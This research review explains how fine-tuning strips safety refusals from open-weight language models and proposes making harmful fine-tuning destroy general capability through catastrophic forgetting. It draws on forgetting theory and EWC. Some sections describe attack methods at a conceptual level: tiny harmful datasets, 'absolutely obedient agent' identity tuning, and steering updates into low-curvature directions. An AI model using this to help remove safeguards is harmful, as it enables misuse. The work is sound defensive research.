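# Using Catastrophic Forgetting as a Defence Against Harmful Fine-Tuning

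## Fine-tuning, forgetting and the proposed defence

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of performance on earlier tasks when a neural network learns a new one. Researchers in continual learning, which studies how to train networks on a sequence of tasks, have spent decades trying to prevent it, but some AI safety researchers want to use it as a defence. Once a developer has released a language model, other people can train it further, including for harmful purposes such as fraud. The proposed defence is to prepare the model before release so that harmful fine-tuning would severely damage its general abilities, while ordinary fine-tuning would not. An attacker could still train the model to stop refusing requests, but it would then perform poorly on all tasks, including harmful ones.

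### Training and fine-tuning

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Its parameters, also called weights, are numbers that determine what the function computes, and training adjusts them. The leading models have more than a trillion parameters, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's AI company.

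To adjust the parameters, a training program needs a measure of error, the loss. For language models this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the wanted text. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives about 0.7, and one in a hundred about 4.6. The program then computes the gradient, which lists for every parameter how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little, and it moves each parameter a short way in the opposite direction:

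$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $L$ for the loss on the current batch of examples, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The formula describes one training step, and gradient descent repeats it many times. The optimisers that people use in practice rescale the gradient, but the principle is the same. Because $L$ covers only the current examples, if a step that helps with them also spoils something the network learned earlier, the formula doesn't account for the damage.

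Developers start with pretraining on an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning comes afterwards: further training of the already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the objective for a chat model as

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\, \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

where $s_i$ is the system prompt (standing instructions to the model), $u_i$ the user's message, $a_i$ the answer that the trainer wants, and $\Delta\theta$ the change to the weights. Safety training is largely fine-tuning too. Developers train the model on sample answers, and then on human judgements of its own answers, until it refuses harmful requests. Harmful fine-tuning runs the same procedure with different answers in the $a_i$ slot.

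Changing every parameter is expensive. Thinking Machines puts the hardware for full fine-tuning at roughly ten times what it takes to run the same model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a much cheaper route, low-rank adaptation. They freeze each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and add a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with the rank $r$ far smaller than either $d$ or $k$. Only $A$ and $B$ change during training. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, as in GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, while a rank-2 correction to it holds 49,152. Hu and colleagues report that a rank of one or two can be enough. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the original. On GPT-3, the method cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes,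 and in one configuration the file that stores a fine-tuned version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

Thinking Machines later found that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets if the adapters cover all the layers, but falls behind when the dataset exceeds the adapter's capacity. This limit gives a defender little protection because harmful datasets can be tiny, as the experiments below show.

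### The discovery of catastrophic forgetting

In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained a standard neural network of the time on 17 sums involving the number one (1 + 1 up to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 up to 1 + 9) until it had learned them thoroughly, then trained it on the 17 corresponding sums with two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of training on the twos. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of the old sums right.

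Researchers already knew that new learning disturbs old learning in such networks, but they were surprised by how quickly the old learning was lost. In a human experiment that McCloskey and Cohen used for comparison, people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the first set gradually. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, saw the same rapid loss as in the earlier networks when a network studied items one after another in memory tasks. He also found that further learning did not steadily improve the networks' ability to tell studied items from new ones, and sometimes made it worse.

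French reports that both papers traced catastrophic forgetting to the single set of weights that all of a network's knowledge shares. This sharing also lets a network generalise, so it could not simply be removed. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a review of the field, still describes deep networks as almost completely lacking the human ability to learn one thing after another.

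### How little training it takes to remove safeguards

The early evidence on language models dates from 2023 and comes from models that are now outdated. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's paid service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had released, on ten harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They then wrote 330 other harmful instructions across 11 categories and had GPT-4 grade each response from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of responses that got a 5. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 1.8% to 88.8%, for less than 20 US cents. For Llama-2, it rose from 0.3% to 50% after five gradient steps, and to 80.3% with fifty examples.

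Ten examples cannot have taught the models how to carry out 330 unrelated requests. The models must have learned how during pretraining, and fine-tuning changed whether they used that knowledge. The researchers likewise interpret safety training as having made only "relatively surface-level changes". Harmless examples also weakened the models' safety. In a second attack, ten innocuous conversations in which the model took on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent" raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to 87.3%. Ordinary instruction-following data, used without ill intent, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8%.

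Qi and colleagues suggested catastrophic forgetting as one possible cause of that last result; the other was a built-in tension between being helpful and being harmless. A controlled experiment supports the first. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on two tasks in both orders, with equal amounts of data. When the model learned a test of social bias first and grade-school science questions second, its accuracy on the bias test dropped from about 98% to 55%. In the reverse order, science accuracy fell by about one point. The asymmetry is not a law. A different safety dataset lost only three points to the same science training, and in another pairing the capability task lost almost 17. Still, across the pairs they tried, the safety tasks were usually the ones to go. (These were mostly multiple-choice tasks, which are some distance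 from refusing a dangerous request.)

Newer models have the same weakness. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) attacked 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, using nine methods and up to 40 combinations of training settings for each pairing of model and method. It scored the responses from 0 to 1 on whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were. Every model had at least one attack that raised its score above 0.74 while lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. Plain LoRA fine-tuning averaged 0.81, and the strongest method averaged 0.84. In a smaller trial on bigger models, 64 harmful examples were enough to bring Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93. The largest models have far more than 70 billion parameters, so applying these results to them is an extrapolation, but the trend from 8 to 70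 billion gives no reason to expect larger models to be more resistant. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (November 2026), which presents a defence for code-writing models, treats the weakness as established.

### Open weights and fine-tuning services

A developer's options for defending against harmful fine-tuning depend on who runs the training. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so the developer can only act once, before release. After that, the attacker chooses the data, learning rate and loss function, and can stop at whichever step gives the best result. If a run ruins the model, the attacker can start again from the original file with gentler settings.

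With a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads data and the provider does the training. The provider can screen the data, mix in safety examples and test the finished model before handing over access. These measures can fail. When Qi and colleagues submitted 100 openly harmful examples, OpenAI's moderation at the time let all of them through. Adding 100 safety examples to that data cut the harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23%, still far above the original 1.8%. But the provider can keep adjusting its checks, which a publisher of open weights cannot do.

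This second setting is changing. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide says the company is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users. OpenAI lists January 6, 2027 as the date it will restrict the creation of new self-serve jobs. Other services give customers more control than OpenAI did. Thinking Machines' Tinker, as *Fine-Tuning Simplified* describes it, leaves the training algorithm to the user while the company's software manages the hardware. Such a provider still owns the machines, but a defence that relies on a fixed training recipe would not work there.

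Hossain and colleagues conclude that any defence that intervenes during fine-tuning, or repairs the model afterwards, requires control that the developer of an open-weight model has given up. Only changes the developer makes before release are included in the download. This is why most of the interest in self-destruction centres on open weights.

### What the attacker needs, and the proposal

Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, describe the attacker as someone with a limited budget: enough to fine-tune a model, far too little to train a comparable one from scratch. The data, training steps and computing power that such a person is willing to spend make up the attack budget. Within it, the attacker wants two things to hold at once. The model has to comply with harmful requests, and it has to remain capable. Write $H$ for a harmfulness score,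 $C$ for a capability score, $\theta_0$ for the released weights and $\theta'$ for the weights after the attack:

$$H(\theta') \ge h \quad \text{and} \quad C(\theta') \ge (1-\delta)\, C(\theta_0)$$

The threshold $h$ is how much compliance the attacker wants, and $\delta$ is the loss of capability they will accept. Hossain and colleagues set $\delta$ at 0.1, and one of their results shows why the limit on lost capability matters. When they searched for the most harmful settings without that limit, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. The model scored as very harmful, but it may well have been too damaged to give anyone practical help. Clumsy harmful fine-tuning can therefore already wreck an undefended model, but attackers can avoid this by fine-tuning carefully. Some misuse, such as generating large amounts of abuse, also needs little capability, so attackers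 with that aim can accept a large $\delta$.

Before release, the developer trains the model so that fine-tuning it to comply with harmful requests also degrades its general capability, meaning its performance on ordinary tasks. An attacker can still fine-tune the model and may get it to comply, but the more it complies, the worse it performs on them. This is a self-destruction defence. An anchoring defence instead aims to stop the harmful training from succeeding. For self-destruction to be worthwhile, the damage must exceed what an undefended model would lose anyway, spare people who fine-tune for legitimate purposes, and last when the attacker keeps training.

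Forgetting is therefore both the problem and the proposed defence. Fine-tuning can make a model forget its safety training, and the defence aims to make harmful fine-tuning erase everything else too. Without a defence, the pattern of forgetting favours the attacker. In the TamperBench results, models lost their refusals but kept at least nine tenths of their measured capability. This is roughly what one would expect if safety training is a thin layer over pretraining on trillions of tokens. The developer has to make the pretrained capabilities as easy to remove as the safety training, but only when the fine-tuning data are harmful.

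## When learning a new task damages an old skill

A training step on one task changes weights that other tasks also use. Interference is the effect of that step on another task's loss. It depends on whether the two tasks push the weights in opposing directions, and on how steeply the other task's loss rises when the weights move.

### The effect of one training step

Suppose a model has already learned an old task, with loss $L_{\text{old}}$, and takes one gradient step on a new task, with loss $L_{\text{new}}$. Let $g_{\text{old}}$ and $g_{\text{new}}$ be the two gradients at the current weights $\theta$. The step moves the weights by $\Delta = -\eta\, g_{\text{new}}$. If the step is small, a second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point by its slope and curvature there, gives the change in the old loss:

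$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta + \Delta) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta) \;\approx\; -\eta\; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}} \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss. It describes how the slope of that loss changes as the weights move.

The dot product of the two gradients is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. If it is positive, the step on the new task also lowers the old loss, but if it is negative, the gradients conflict and the step raises the old loss. With $g_{\text{old}} = (2, 1)$ and $g_{\text{new}} = (-1, 1)$, the dot product is $-1$, so a step at a learning rate of 0.1 raises the old loss by 0.1, ignoring curvature.

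For a skill that the model has finished learning, this gradient term nearly vanishes. Training has converged when no small change to the weights lowers the loss any further. At that point $g_{\text{old}}$ is close to zero, and so is its dot product with any other gradient. Only the curvature term remains:

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta + \Delta) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta) \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta$$

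Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, derive this formula for a network that learns two tasks in turn, where $\Delta$ is the total change in the weights from the end of the first task to the end of the second. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, apply the same formula to pretrained language models.

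Suppose a model has only two weights and sits at the minimum of its old loss, with curvature 10 along one axis and 0.1 along the other. A move of $(\Delta_1, \Delta_2)$ raises the old loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}(10\,\Delta_1^2 + 0.1\,\Delta_2^2)$. Moving one unit along the steep axis raises it by 5, while moving one unit along the flat axis raises it by 0.05. It takes ten units along the flat axis to do as much damage as one unit along the steep one. In a real network, the axes are the eigenvectors of $H$, each of which combines many weights, and the curvatures are their eigenvalues.

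The gradient term is negligible only near the minimum. Once the model has moved one unit along the steep axis, the old loss has a slope of 10. Moving a further 0.1 in the same direction adds 1.05 to the loss, 1 from the slope and 0.05 from the curvature. Two tasks that show no conflict at the start of fine-tuning can therefore conflict strongly a few steps later. Even at convergence, the gradient for one narrow ability may still be sizeable, because pretraining drives the gradient of the overall loss towards zero, not the gradient for each ability.

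### How well curvature predicts forgetting

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested the idea on Permuted MNIST, where each task is to recognise handwritten digits after a different fixed shuffling of the pixels. They trained some networks under "stable" settings, which favour flat minima, and others under "plastic" settings, which do not. The techniques they studied for flattening minima include dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and a learning rate that starts high and decays. The forgetting score was 1.61 with stable settings for both tasks, 4.77 with stable settings for the first task only, 12.45 with stable settings for the second only, and 19.37 with plastic settings for both. The flatness of the old task's minimum therefore mattered most, as the formula predicts.

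Watts and colleagues pretrained language models to reach flatter minima using sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains towards weights whose loss stays low under small disturbances. They fine-tuned a 60-million-parameter model on code and compared it with a conventionally pretrained one at equal fine-tuning loss. Its pretraining loss rose by 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the conventional model. A short phase of sharpness-aware minimisation on an already pretrained one-billion-parameter model cut forgetting after mathematical fine-tuning by 31%. Conventionally pretrained models also became more fragile the longer they were pretrained. These models are tiny by current standards, and the method may change more than curvature, but the results are consistent with flatter minima reducing forgetting.

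The direction of the update is harder to reason about. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the displacement as roughly random relative to the old task's steep directions. In a space with millions of dimensions, a random displacement is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so it should mostly miss the few steep ones. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, measured this and found that new-task updates do not miss them. Nearly 10% of the update, measured by squared length, lay along the steepest 0.06% of directions. They separate the damage into factors:

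$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta + \Delta) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta) \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\;\alpha\;\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\;\bar{\kappa}$$

where $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is the distance moved, $\bar{\kappa}$ the average curvature over all directions, and $\alpha$ the number of times steeper than average the chosen direction is. Imagine a million directions, of which a hundred have curvature 10 and the rest are flat. The average curvature is 0.001, so a random move of length one costs about 0.0005, while a move along one of the steep directions costs 5. That is an $\alpha$ of 10,000. In the experiments $\alpha$ was of the order of a thousand. Without the alignment, forgetting would have been negligible.

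Peng and colleagues also compared the two terms of the expansion. The curvature term tracked the rise in the loss on the old task well, especially early in training. The gradient term captured little of that rise, and sometimes predicted that performance on the old task would improve.

All of this holds only for small weight changes, though, and fine-tuning can make larger ones. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) made small changes to the weights of language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters during LoRA fine-tuning. They predicted how each change would affect the model's preference for the right answer to a factual question, and their predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.974 or better. But five preregistered forecasts of actual forgetting, based on the same measurements, failed. In Qwen3-0.6B, forgetting a single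 fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than the largest one on which they had tested their predictions.

Their model is first-order, and they prove that adding curvature cannot fix it in general, because two systems can agree near the starting point in every derivative up to any chosen order and still behave differently further out. They could, however, bound the risk for some facts, using a bound that allowed for drift in the measurements during the run. This bound held in all 112 combinations of model, data and settings, but it covered only facts for which the drift was small compared with the margin by which the model preferred the right answer.

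In fine-tuning runs on three models, *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) found the same problem with a method that removes each update's conflict with a stored gradient from the old task. One run on a Mistral model satisfied this constraint at all 128 updates. Yet the Mistral models lost an average of 97 points on the old task, exactly as much as with no constraint. Recomputing the old-task gradient at the current weights showed that 505 of 609 sampled updates the method had corrected still conflicted with it. The stored gradient being out of date may not fully explain the forgetting, since the experiments did not separate its effect from that of curvature.

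### Representational overlap

The formula takes the two gradients as given. To see why two tasks would interfere in the first place, look at a single layer with weight matrix $W$, which receives activations $h$ and outputs $Wh$. For one training example, the gradient with respect to $W$ is $\delta h^\top$, where $\delta$ is the error signal that comes back from the later layers. A step on a new input therefore changes the layer's output for an old input by

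$$\Delta W\, h_{\text{old}} \;=\; -\eta\;\delta_{\text{new}}\,(h_{\text{new}} \cdot h_{\text{old}})$$

If the two inputs activate the same features, $h_{\text{new}} \cdot h_{\text{old}}$ is large and the layer's output for the old input shifts. If they share no features, the dot product is zero and that output doesn't change, no matter how large the step was. Representational overlap is the degree to which two tasks rely on the same activations or weights.

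*PLATE* (Cosentino, 2026) proves that there is no forgetting if the update has no effect on any old input at any layer. If a method instead restricts training to updates that nearly avoid the old features, some permitted update still raises the old loss by an amount that grows with the square of the remaining overlap. This second result relies on an assumption linking curvature to changes in the model's output.

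Researchers measure overlap in several ways. The most direct is to add up the products of matching features for pairs of inputs, one from each task:

$$\Theta(x, x') \;=\; \sum_{\mu} g_\mu(x)\, g_\mu(x')$$

where $g_\mu(x)$ is the strength of feature $\mu$ on input $x$. A related tool, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two sets of activations for the same inputs. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the centred activations, with one row per input, then

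$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) \;=\; \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Because both sets of activations must come from the same inputs, CKA is mostly useful for checking how much a layer has changed during training, which is a different thing from how much two tasks share. For large language models, *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) proposes a curvature-based quantity, relative critical sharpness, as an estimate of the overlap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuning dataset.

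### Which layers change

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, used CKA to locate forgetting inside image classifiers. They split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, into two tasks of five classes each, and trained three standard kinds of network on one task and then the other. Each task had its own output layer, and the rest of the network was shared. Accuracy on the first task fell as follows:

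| First-task accuracy | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the second task | 86.9% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| After the second task | 47.5% | 59.2% | 58.8% |
| After the second task, with a new linear classifier on the internal activations | 80.2% | 75.9% | 79.0% |

Layers near the input hardly changed during the second task, while layers near the output changed a lot. Two interventions suggest that the changes near the output caused the forgetting. Freezing the layers nearest the input during the second task did little harm to accuracy on that task, so the network could learn it without changing them. After training on both tasks, resetting the layers nearest the output to their values from the end of the first task restored much more first-task accuracy than resetting the same number nearest the input.

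The last row of the table shows that most of the lost accuracy was recoverable. A linear classifier trained on the activations of the network that had "forgotten" the first task got within about one point of the original accuracy for ResNet and VGG. The same classifier on the activations of an untrained network reached only 42% to 54%, so the information came from what the network had learned. For a defender who wants lasting damage, a low score is therefore not proof that a capability is gone.

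Ramasesh and colleagues found the same pattern of change across layers when they changed only the images and kept the task the same. Elastic weight consolidation and replay, two standard remedies for forgetting, both worked mainly by keeping the later layers stable. Widening the networks, over a roughly tenfold range of parameter counts, had little effect on how much they forgot.

### Whether intermediate similarity is worst

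Ramasesh and colleagues got contradictory results when they tested the natural expectation that similar tasks interfere less. In one experiment, a network learned to tell apart two animals or two objects, such as a ship and a truck, and then trained on another pair. It forgot less when the second pair was of the same kind as the first. In the other experiment, the network first learned four classes, two animals and two objects, and then trained on a pair from only one kind. It forgot the original classes of the other kind less than those of the same kind.

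Their explanation is that similarity depends on how the network represents the images, and that this in turn depends on its training. A network that has only ever compared animals has no reason to represent objects differently, so every pair looks fairly similar to it. A network that has learned animals and objects together keeps them apart. To analyse this, they studied a simplified model in which the features stay fixed during the second task and only the final layer learns. The change in the model's output on an old input $x$ then obeys

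$$|\Delta f(x)| \;\le\; \eta\;\lVert\vec{\Theta}(x)\rVert\;\left\lVert\frac{\partial \vec{L}}{\partial f}\right\rVert$$

The right side contains the overlap between $x$ and the new training data, and the size of the model's errors on that data. With no overlap, nothing changes. If the new task is identical to the old one, the overlap is complete, but a trained model makes few errors and has little left to learn. Forgetting should peak between these extremes, where overlap and errors can both be substantial.

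To test the prediction, they mixed the images and labels of a dissimilar second task with those of the original task in varying proportions. Forgetting was greatest at intermediate mixtures. It was milder when they added a third class of assorted other images to the original task, which encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar images differently. The mixing experiment is an imperfect test, because blending labels and images changes more than similarity, and one end of the scale is just more training on the original task. But the two results together fit the explanation well.

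Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, found the same peak in forgetting in a setting where they could set task similarity exactly. Two small "teacher" networks, each with one hidden unit, define the tasks by labelling random inputs. A "student" network with two hidden units learns from one teacher and then the other, keeping its input weights but getting a new output layer for the second teacher. Similarity is the cosine $V$ of the angle between the teachers' input weights. They derived equations for the student's error that become exact as the number of inputs grows, and simulations with 10,000 inputs matched them closely. Forgetting was small at $V = 0$ and $V = 1$ and largest in between, even though the student had enough units to represent both teachers perfectly.

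*Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022) attributes the peak in forgetting at intermediate task similarity to a trade-off between re-using hidden units and activating spare ones. When two tasks are nearly the same, re-use does no harm. When they are very different, the network can use spare units instead. In between, it tends to re-use units and then has to overwrite their old function.

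Linear regression gives the same answer for a single pass through the tasks, and a different one for repeated passes. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, studied models with more weights than data, trained to a perfect fit on each task in turn. They describe the similarity of two tasks by the angles between the spaces that the tasks' inputs span. The model forgets nothing, whatever the labels, exactly when every one of these angles is 0° or 90°. With a single angle $\theta$, the worst-case forgetting after $k$ rounds of training, alternating between the tasks, is

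$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\cos^2\theta)^{k-1}\,(1 - \cos^2\theta)$$

After one pass through both tasks ($k = 2$), forgetting is greatest when the angle between them is 45°, where it is 0.125, compared with about 0.015 at 10° or 80°. After ten passes ($k = 20$), it is greatest at about 13°, where it is only 0.009, and at 45° it is below one in a million. Repeated passes reduce forgetting faster when the angle is larger, so after many passes it is greatest for tasks that are nearly aligned.

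The claim that intermediate similarity is worst is too simple, even for models this basic, because the result depends on when one measures forgetting and on what "similar" refers to. Lee and colleagues found that the most forgetting a student reached at any point in training was greatest in a narrow band of high similarity. Moderate similarity was worst only for forgetting measured at the end of training. They also distinguish similar features from similar readouts, meaning the way a network combines its features into an answer. Sorting digits into odd and even, and sorting them into low and high, can use the same features with different readouts. Counting blue squares and counting red circles needs different features but can use the same readout. At a fixed total of the two similarities, forgetting was worst when they were about equal.

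Some recent results show no peak in forgetting at intermediate levels of task similarity. *Formalizing Forgetting* (Cao, Cheng and Shen, 2026) measures dissimilarity by the distance between the best weights for each task, and derives an upper limit on forgetting that never falls as this distance grows. Its experiments with small image classifiers were consistent with this limit, but the paper notes that such a limit could not reveal a peak in the middle even if one existed. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no statistically significant effect of task similarity on its own, and suggests that the effect depends on how complex the tasks are.

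Forgetting also depends on whether tasks share an output layer. *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (Shan, Li and Sompolinsky, 2024) reports that when all tasks share one, measures of feature similarity and of similarity between the tasks' rules are enough to predict a wide range of behaviour. When each task has its own output layer, forgetting is milder, but below a certain similarity the network retains the old tasks perfectly and completely fails to generalise on the new one. A language model uses one output layer for everything, so the shared case is the closer comparison.

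Peng and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the simple theories. They found that new-task updates aligned with the old task's steep directions even when the tasks had almost nothing in common. In one test, the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences. In another, they rotated the inputs at random to remove the kind of similarity that linear theory depends on. They trace the alignment to the weight matrices. Training on the old task leaves these matrices with low rank, so a few directions carry most of the signal. Activations move forwards and error signals backwards through these directions, which confines the old loss's steep directions and the new task's gradients to the same small subspace. For deep linear networks, they show mathematically that the effect grows with depth and changes abruptly between one layer and two. Single-layer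 models, including linear regression, leave out this source of forgetting.

The two factors in the bound from Ramasesh and colleagues, feature overlap between tasks and initial error on the new task, can still serve as a rough guide to harmful fine-tuning. Harmful fine-tuning uses the same kinds of prompt as safety training but trains the opposite answers, so the overlap is close to complete and the initial errors are large. Refusals should therefore be the first behaviour the model loses. Arithmetic and knowledge of history should suffer less, because they share fewer features with those prompts and the new answers don't contradict them. This reasoning extrapolates from image classifiers, but it fits the results of Qi and colleagues and Hossain and colleagues, whose language models stopped refusing but mostly kept their general capability.

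### What a defender would want

Let $H_{\text{gen}}$ be the Hessian of the loss on general skills at the released weights, $\Delta_{\text{harm}}$ the weight change that harmful fine-tuning produces, and $\Delta_{\text{benign}}$ the change from ordinary fine-tuning. A self-destruction defence needs

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta_{\text{harm}}^\top H_{\text{gen}}\,\Delta_{\text{harm}} \;\text{ large}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta_{\text{benign}}^\top H_{\text{gen}}\,\Delta_{\text{benign}} \;\text{ small}$$

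In the two-weight example, harmful updates should point along the axis with curvature 10 and ordinary updates along the axis with curvature 0.1. The developer can try to change the direction of harmful updates, or how sharply the loss curves in their current direction. The developer can also change the gradient term by training the model so that the gradients of harmful and general tasks oppose each other from the start.

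Making the old loss steeper in every direction would not affect only harmful fine-tuning. If new-task updates naturally follow the steep directions of the old loss, as Peng and colleagues observed, then updates from a hospital's fine-tuning on medical notes would follow them too. The defender needs directions that are followed only by updates from harmful data.

The existing curvature of the loss may also favour the attacker. Ung and colleagues estimated the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after training on each of their tasks. Two of the three safety tasks had markedly sharper minima than the capability tasks. The third did not, and it was also the one the model forgot least. If this pattern holds more widely, a given amount of weight change damages refusals more than skills, and the defender has to make skills the more easily damaged of the two.

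The attacker has control over how far the weights move. The damage grows with the square of $\lVert\Delta\rVert$, so an attacker who gets compliance with half the weight change does a quarter of the damage to the model's other skills. This probably explains how undefended models can lose their refusals with so little other damage, because a few steps on ten examples do not move the weights far. For the defence to work, the curvature along the harmful direction has to be high enough that even a short move does a lot of damage.

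An informed attacker can also steer updates away from directions that damage the old skill. *CurvDelta* (2026) describes a method for unlearning, the removal of chosen knowledge from a model, that confines updates to directions in which the loss on the material to be preserved has low curvature. At the highest learning rate tested, updates confined to steep or random directions damaged general performance, while updates in the flat directions removed more of the targeted knowledge and left general performance intact. The method has a benign purpose, but someone removing refusals could use it with a sample of ordinary text, since estimating the flat directions took little data. In the two-weight example, if a move of three units along the flat axis also produces compliance, it raises the loss on the old skill by 0.45 instead of 5. A defence based on curvature would have to make every such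 route steep, including routes that plain gradient descent would never take.

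## Elastic weight consolidation and replay

Continual-learning researchers developed the idea of steering weight updates into flat directions to protect old skills, and an attacker can use it for the same purpose. Its best-known form is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights in proportion to their estimated importance for earlier tasks. The main alternative is replay, which mixes old data, or imitations of it, into the new training data. Both matter to a defender because EWC depends on an estimate of where a skill is fragile, and an attacker can use replay to keep the skill.

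### How EWC works

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) starts from the observation that many settings of a large network's weights perform equally well. There is therefore probably a setting near $\theta_A^*$, the weights that solve an old task A, that also solves a new task B. EWC is a way to find that setting without A's data.

The justification is Bayesian. Treat training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. If the data for the two tasks, $D_A$ and $D_B$, are independent, Bayes' rule gives

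$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) - \log p(D_B)$$

The first term on the right is minus the loss on task B, and the last does not depend on the weights. All the information about task A is in the middle term, the probability of the weights after training on A. Nobody can compute this exactly for a real network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian centred on $\theta_A^*$ that treats each weight as independent of the others. The logarithm of a Gaussian is quadratic, so the approximation gives a quadratic penalty for moving each weight, which is steeper for weights where the Gaussian is narrower.

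They take the narrowness from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x, \theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right] \quad \text{at } \theta = \theta_A^*$$

To estimate the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, one runs examples from the old task through the trained network, computes the gradient for each example separately, squares every entry and averages the squares. At the optimum the gradients average to about zero, but their squares do not. If a weight's gradient is 3 for one example and −3 for another, the average is zero, but the mean square is 9, and the answers to both examples depend on that weight. Near a minimum the Fisher matrix matches the curvature of the old loss, so this method estimates curvature with little computation. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the full matrix would have 49 quintillion entries, while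 the diagonal has 7 billion. Ramasesh and colleagues found that 200 examples gave a stable estimate for their CIFAR-10 networks.

The network then trains on task B with the loss

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{A,i}^*)^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. The name comes from picturing each weight on a spring attached to its old value, with stiffer springs for more important weights.

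Suppose there are two weights, the old optimum is $(0, 0)$, and the importances are 10 and 0.1. The new task's loss is half the squared distance to $(1, 1)$, and $\lambda = 1$. Training without the penalty moves the weights to $(1, 1)$, where the old loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(10 + 0.1) = 5.05$. With the penalty, each weight settles at $1/(1 + F_i)$, which gives about $(0.09, 0.91)$, and the old loss is 0.083. The new loss still falls from 1 to 0.42, almost entirely through the second weight, which has little importance for the old task.

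A penalty that treated both weights alike would do worse. To hold the old loss at 0.083, the weights would have to settle near $(0.13, 0.13)$, where the new loss is still 0.76. EWC has a trade-off too, since raising $\lambda$ to 10 cuts the old loss to 0.013 but leaves the new loss at 0.62.

### The original experiments

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on Permuted MNIST, digit-recognition tasks with shuffled pixels. With plain gradient descent, a network forgot the first task as it learned the second. A uniform penalty on all weights protected the first task but restricted the weights too much for the network to learn the second properly. With EWC, the network retained the first task and learned the second, and errors grew only modestly over a long sequence of tasks. Earlier attempts had achieved reasonable results on at most two shufflings. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting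 in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025), a replication that reuses the original title, confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting on this benchmark and on rotated digits, though the network learns new tasks slightly less well.

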